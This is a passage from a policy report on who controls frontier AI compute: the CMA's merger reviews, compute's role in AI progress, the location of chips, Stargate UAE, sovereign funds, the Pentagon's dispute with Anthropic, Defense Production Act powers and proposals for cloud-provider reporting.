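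The CMA decided that it had no power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The decision is often read as a clearance, but the CMA said expressly that it had not found the partnership to be free of competition concerns. When Microsoft gained its influence in 2019, OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK and the CMA saw no reason to investigate. By the time OpenAI was important, the deadline for a review had long passed. Merger law is poorly suited to these partnerships, because a supplier can gain influence over a small laboratory and keep that influence as the laboratory becomes one of the world's most valuable companies.

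Anthropic is no longer small enough for a new deal with it to avoid UK merger review on turnover alone. The UK raised the turnover threshold to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic would exceed it if about 0.2 per cent of its current revenue came from the UK. The CMA would still have to show that the deal created or increased a supplier's influence over Anthropic. Under its guidance at the time of these cases, the CMA might examine any shareholding of 15 per cent or more, and Google's agreement with Anthropic limits Google's shareholding to 14.99 per cent. The closeness of the two figures could be a coincidence, and the CMA can also find influence below 15 per cent.

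### Action since the three inquiries

Regulators have since begun to examine the cloud companies' wider market power. In July 2025 the CMA finished a separate investigation of the cloud market and found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of UK spending on cloud infrastructure. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it set rules for how they treat customers. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations of both companies' cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest digital platforms.

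Private plaintiffs have tested the foreclosure argument more directly. In October 2025, ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in California, claiming that it had used its exclusive right to supply OpenAI to restrict the supply of compute and keep ChatGPT's price high. No public case seems to challenge a dedicated campus itself. Such a case would be difficult because the plaintiff would have to show that it could have obtained the campus's chips and that no other supplier could have met its needs.

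### How far compute decides who leads

A large campus is a less serious barrier to rivals if better algorithms matter more than chips. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that recent gains have come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more capability from the same compute. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also credited better algorithms with much of the recent improvement.

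According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the limit includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

The price of a single training run does not keep newcomers out of frontier AI. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 42 million chip-hours on H100s working at a third of their rated speed. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that would cost roughly $105 million. Many start-ups have raised more than that, and the JUPITER supercomputer could complete the run in 73 days.

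They would first have to know what to run. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on compute for research and development in the first half of 2026, enough for some 60 such runs. Much of that probably went into experiments to find out which methods work. That would explain why Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the gains but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly gives a guess that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress, and includes compute for experiments among the things that algorithmic progress requires.

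*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a developer with an equally good research staff and a tenth of the leader's compute would progress at about 35 per cent of the leader's speed. To keep up, it would need between six and seven times as much research labour. The exponents are rough guesses, but the disadvantage is large for any similar values.

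Small developers may also be unable to recognise the best ideas. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In an invented example, a design that uses only part of the model for each token saves about 10 per cent at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university that tested it only at the smaller scale might reasonably drop it.

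Compute alone isn't enough to lead in AI. SpaceXAI had so much that it rented a whole data centre to Anthropic, whose models were selling far better than its own. Meta's laboratory had almost as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025 but was still trying to catch up. Chinese companies owned only about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, yet Epoch AI described freely downloadable models like DeepSeek's as not too far behind the frontier in quality. Ideas spread through publications, departing employees and the models themselves, so followers can often copy a method without paying for all the failed experiments behind it.

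Compute may become more decisive because AI is doing more of the research. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research came from AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half and attributes much of the rest to the growth of research compute. The two explanations are hard to separate because AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a developer short of chips will increasingly be short of research labour too.

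## Government power over the campuses

A government can override the contracts that divide control of a campus. It can tax the site, inspect it, refuse it a permit, cut off its power or, in some emergencies, claim its output. These powers depend mainly on where the machines are, even if the owner, operator and developer are all foreign.

### Which countries host the compute

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate relies on customs records, which are useful because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, and most must then cross a border to reach their users. The US share is still growing, and was 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News's report on the same research.

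China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but its average chip has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere, partly because US export controls keep the best ones out. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Ten per cent is about twice the share that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips, which the ownership figures leave out, may explain much of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about 3 per cent of the world total.

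In early 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put the US share at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. It counted known supercomputers instead of chip shipments, so the two sets of figures can't be compared to tell whether either share has fallen. More importantly, it found that companies' share of the computing power rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 to 15 per cent. A government that wants to use frontier compute now usually has to get it from a company.

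All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than the New Carlisle campus, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). The paper's financial model suggests that governments attract data centres mainly by letting them open quickly. In the model, a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW site in the US more than $500 million over its life, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost it.

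### How the US reaches sites abroad

The US government can act on many foreign sites through the companies that run them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied 775 data centre projects outside the US and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US court order can require such a company to hand over data it controls, even if it is stored abroad.

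But the host government can also give the operator orders, and the two sets of orders may conflict. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that a host could lawfully force a company to disclose data or change how it runs a site. If much of the US AI industry came to depend on foreign campuses, hosts could also use them as leverage in unrelated disputes. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) cautions that neither the location of a company's headquarters nor that of its facilities is enough to give a government control.

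The other US power is control over chip exports. A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to ship advanced AI chips to many countries. BIS can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as security measures at the data centre. These controls work best before delivery. Once the chips are running, the US can punish a violation or withhold the next shipment, but it cannot turn the chips off remotely.

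Smuggling also weakens the licences. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. That gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### Stargate UAE

OpenAI's planned cluster in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5 GW campus, is subject to all of these powers. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described a 1 GW cluster, with the first 200 MW due in 2026, and said the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would also invest in Stargate sites in the US. Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub* describes most of the companies' roles.

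| Party | Role | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company | Builds the site and probably owns it | Cut the power or cooling |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Operate the cluster | Stop jobs and disable accounts |
| Nvidia | Supplies GB300 systems | Withhold updates and spare parts |
| UAE government | Hosts the site | Inspect, regulate or seize it |
| US government | Controls chip exports | Block new chips, and give orders to OpenAI and Oracle |

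G42 is hard to separate from the UAE government because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. The US and UAE governments agreed in 2025 to reserve the campus's compute for US hyperscalers and approved cloud companies. If they keep to that agreement, Emirati customers will mostly have to rent computing in their own country from American companies.

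The US used its control over chips to get investment as well as security. In autumn 2025, the government wouldn't authorise deliveries of Nvidia chips to the UAE until the country had finalised its investments in the US, which frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. In November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements, but the department didn't publish the detailed terms. Those chips would provide roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents and use less than half of the first 200 MW.

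The US has since given up much of this control. In July 2026 it moved the UAE into its most trusted group for exports. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the UAE government, G42 and US companies including OpenAI and Oracle can now import advanced chips without individual licences. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, objected that this would worsen the chip shortage and slow AI development in the US, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). The Commerce Department could reverse the decision, but many of the chips would already have arrived by then.

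Neither government can fully protect the campus. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, and Iran later named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. By September the UAE was revising the 5 GW plan, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The UAE now intends to build a network of smaller, hardened sites (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026). The network would be harder to destroy in one attack, but there would be more sites to guard and inspect.

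By early December 2026, G42's data centre company had finished the first two buildings, which total 200 MW, and was starting to test their equipment, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The cluster had been due to start running in the third quarter.

### The British and Norwegian sites

A host government's powers over a campus are of little use if the developer doesn't build it. In 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate sites in Norway and Britain, both with Nscale. The Norwegian site, at Narvik, was to have 230 MW of capacity and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. The British project was to start with up to 8,000 chips and possibly grow to 31,000.

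In April 2026 OpenAI paused the British project, blaming energy costs and regulation. Britain had promised faster planning decisions and grid connections for AI sites, but it had no way to hold OpenAI to the plan. Also in April, Microsoft agreed to take capacity at Narvik that Nscale had intended for OpenAI, so Norway will still get a large AI data centre.

### What sovereign funds get for their money

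Governments also own parts of AI developers and data centres through investment funds. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In October 2025 it joined BlackRock, Nvidia, Microsoft and others in a $40 billion deal to buy Aligned Data Centers, which has dozens of sites in the Americas. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, owns shares in Anthropic and will own part of Theseus.

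The shares give these funds little direct power. Anthropic's founders and its trust control the company, so a fund with a few per cent of the shares couldn't decide what it trains or whom it serves. A stake in a data centre carries more practical rights. The owners can choose tenants, set the rent and end a lease if the tenant stops paying, but these rights don't give them access to the servers.

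US law also encourages foreign funds to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can review even a small stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat or access to private technical information. It can impose conditions, and the president can block the deal. A government-controlled fund generally must notify the committee before it buys 25 per cent or more of the votes in such a company.

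A fund may have more influence over a developer that hopes to raise money from it again. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. He worried that the prospect of future investment would give Gulf states "soft power" and make their requests harder to refuse.

OpenAI seems more exposed to this than Anthropic. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, energy companies and state investors, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Abu Dhabi could therefore be OpenAI's investor, customer, landlord and regulator at once. There seems to be no public case of a sovereign fund using its stake to decide what a developer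 runs.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government came closest to cutting a frontier developer off from its compute in February 2026. Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

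When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He wrote on X that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have large military contracts, so on a literal reading they would have had to stop renting computing to Anthropic, which would have lost most of its compute, including the New Carlisle campus.

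The formal designation followed within a week and was much narrower. It restricted the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon but didn't stop suppliers from serving Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would keep offering Claude to customers for other work. At a hearing in March, a government lawyer acknowledged that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

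The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Amodei met senior White House officials in April, but the cases continued. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform some national security tasks. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

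The threat to Anthropic's compute didn't last, and its suppliers don't seem to have been deterred. Amazon announced its $100 billion agreement with Anthropic about two months after Hegseth's post, and SpaceX, another military contractor, followed in May. A similar threat might work better against a smaller developer, because its suppliers would lose less by dropping it.

The government can also give orders directly to AI developers instead of going through the suppliers. Defense.info, a defence commentary site, reports that in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most capable models, which briefly took the models offline worldwide. If this account is right, a single order to the developer affected every campus at once.

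### Whether a president could redirect a campus

Before the designation, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president power over private industry. Congress passed most of the Act for limited periods, so those parts can expire.

The best-established power is the priority order. The government can require a company to accept an order needed for national defence and fill it before other customers' orders. The Pentagon does this routinely for weapons parts, and the Act covers services as well as goods. The government pays for what it orders, and the Act protects the supplier from paying damages to customers whose orders it has to delay.

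If the government ordered 100 MW of computing from Amazon at New Carlisle, Amazon would have little basis for refusing, because it already sells computing there. Anthropic would lose about 79,000 H100-equivalents, or a tenth of the campus, and probably couldn't sue Amazon for the loss. The contract would determine whether Anthropic could reduce its minimum payments.

The same order would be harder to place at Anthropic's leased campus in Kentucky. TeraWulf, which supplies the buildings and power but not the computing, could reject it. Anthropic will control the computing there but plans to use it itself, and Commerce Department rules generally let a company refuse an order for something it produces only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. The department can override that exception. The government could also demand priority access to Claude instead, since Anthropic sells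 access to it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act could force a developer to remove a model's safeguards. Supporters of a broad reading point out that the Act refers to services in general terms. Opponents reply that a model without safeguards would be a new product, and that forcing a company to create one might violate its free speech rights. The government never tested this against Anthropic.

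The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. This might allow the government to ration compute, or perhaps to stop a training run by assigning the machines to other work. To control the general civilian market for a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't be met otherwise. No president seems to have used this power on AI compute, so a court would have little precedent.

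The Defense Production Act doesn't let the president seize a campus. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that expire in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't take over steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Narrower laws still let the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for military goods, and take over or close wire communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. It is unclear whether either law would cover a data centre. If the government did take a campus, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation.

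### Asking cloud companies to report large AI users

Most proposals for routine oversight would use cloud companies as intermediaries. Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that these companies check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute, keep records, and report to the government any training runs above a threshold. The companies could also verify some of what customers said about their work and, in serious cases, suspend customers.

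A cloud company could do basic monitoring of large training runs without reading the customer's data, because it already counts chip-hours for billing and may be able to tell training from inference. But a customer could split a run of 10²⁶ operations evenly among five companies, each of which would see only 2 × 10²⁵. A regulator would need reports from all five to detect the full run.

The US government began to adopt parts of this idea. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the most powerful models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. The initial threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s, and New Carlisle now has about 16 times that. The order also required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who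 trained large models.

The department proposed detailed rules in 2024 but hadn't finished them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Trump administration also dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule before it took effect. That rule would have put limited controls on cloud access.

Congress has since concentrated on China. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that a Chinese company can legally rent American chips that it isn't allowed to buy, even in a data centre inside the US. For example, the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. BIS could restrict such rentals abroad through conditions on chip licences, but historically it hasn't. It has few powers over rentals inside the US, because selling chips to a US company for use there isn't an export.

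The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by treating remote access as an export. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House had passed a revised version by May 2026. Tan thinks some restriction will eventually be necessary if the US wants to keep frontier AI from China, but doubts checking customers would be easy. They can hide behind shell companies or split their work among data centres, and BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on hardware. A ban could also push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips and deprive US intelligence agencies of information about what Chinese developers are doing.

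A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Neither bill targets American developers, so a cloud company still wouldn't have to tell the government that OpenAI or Anthropic had begun an unusually large training run.

Campuses that AI developers lease directly would weaken a reporting system that relied on cloud companies. At New Carlisle, Amazon has its own record of how much computing Anthropic uses. In Kentucky, TeraWulf will have only the electricity readings. Anthropic will have the detailed records, and a government that wanted to check them would need to send its own inspectors or require whichever contractor runs the servers to report. A contractor that earned most of its income from Anthropic might be reluctant to report on it.

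A rule like Biden's would still cover a leased campus, because it applied to anyone who possessed a large cluster as well as to companies that rented one out. The government would learn that the cluster existed, but would have to rely more on the developer's own account of how it was used. This may matter less than it seems, because Amazon isn't impartial either, with a stake worth more than $200 billion in the company it would be reporting on.
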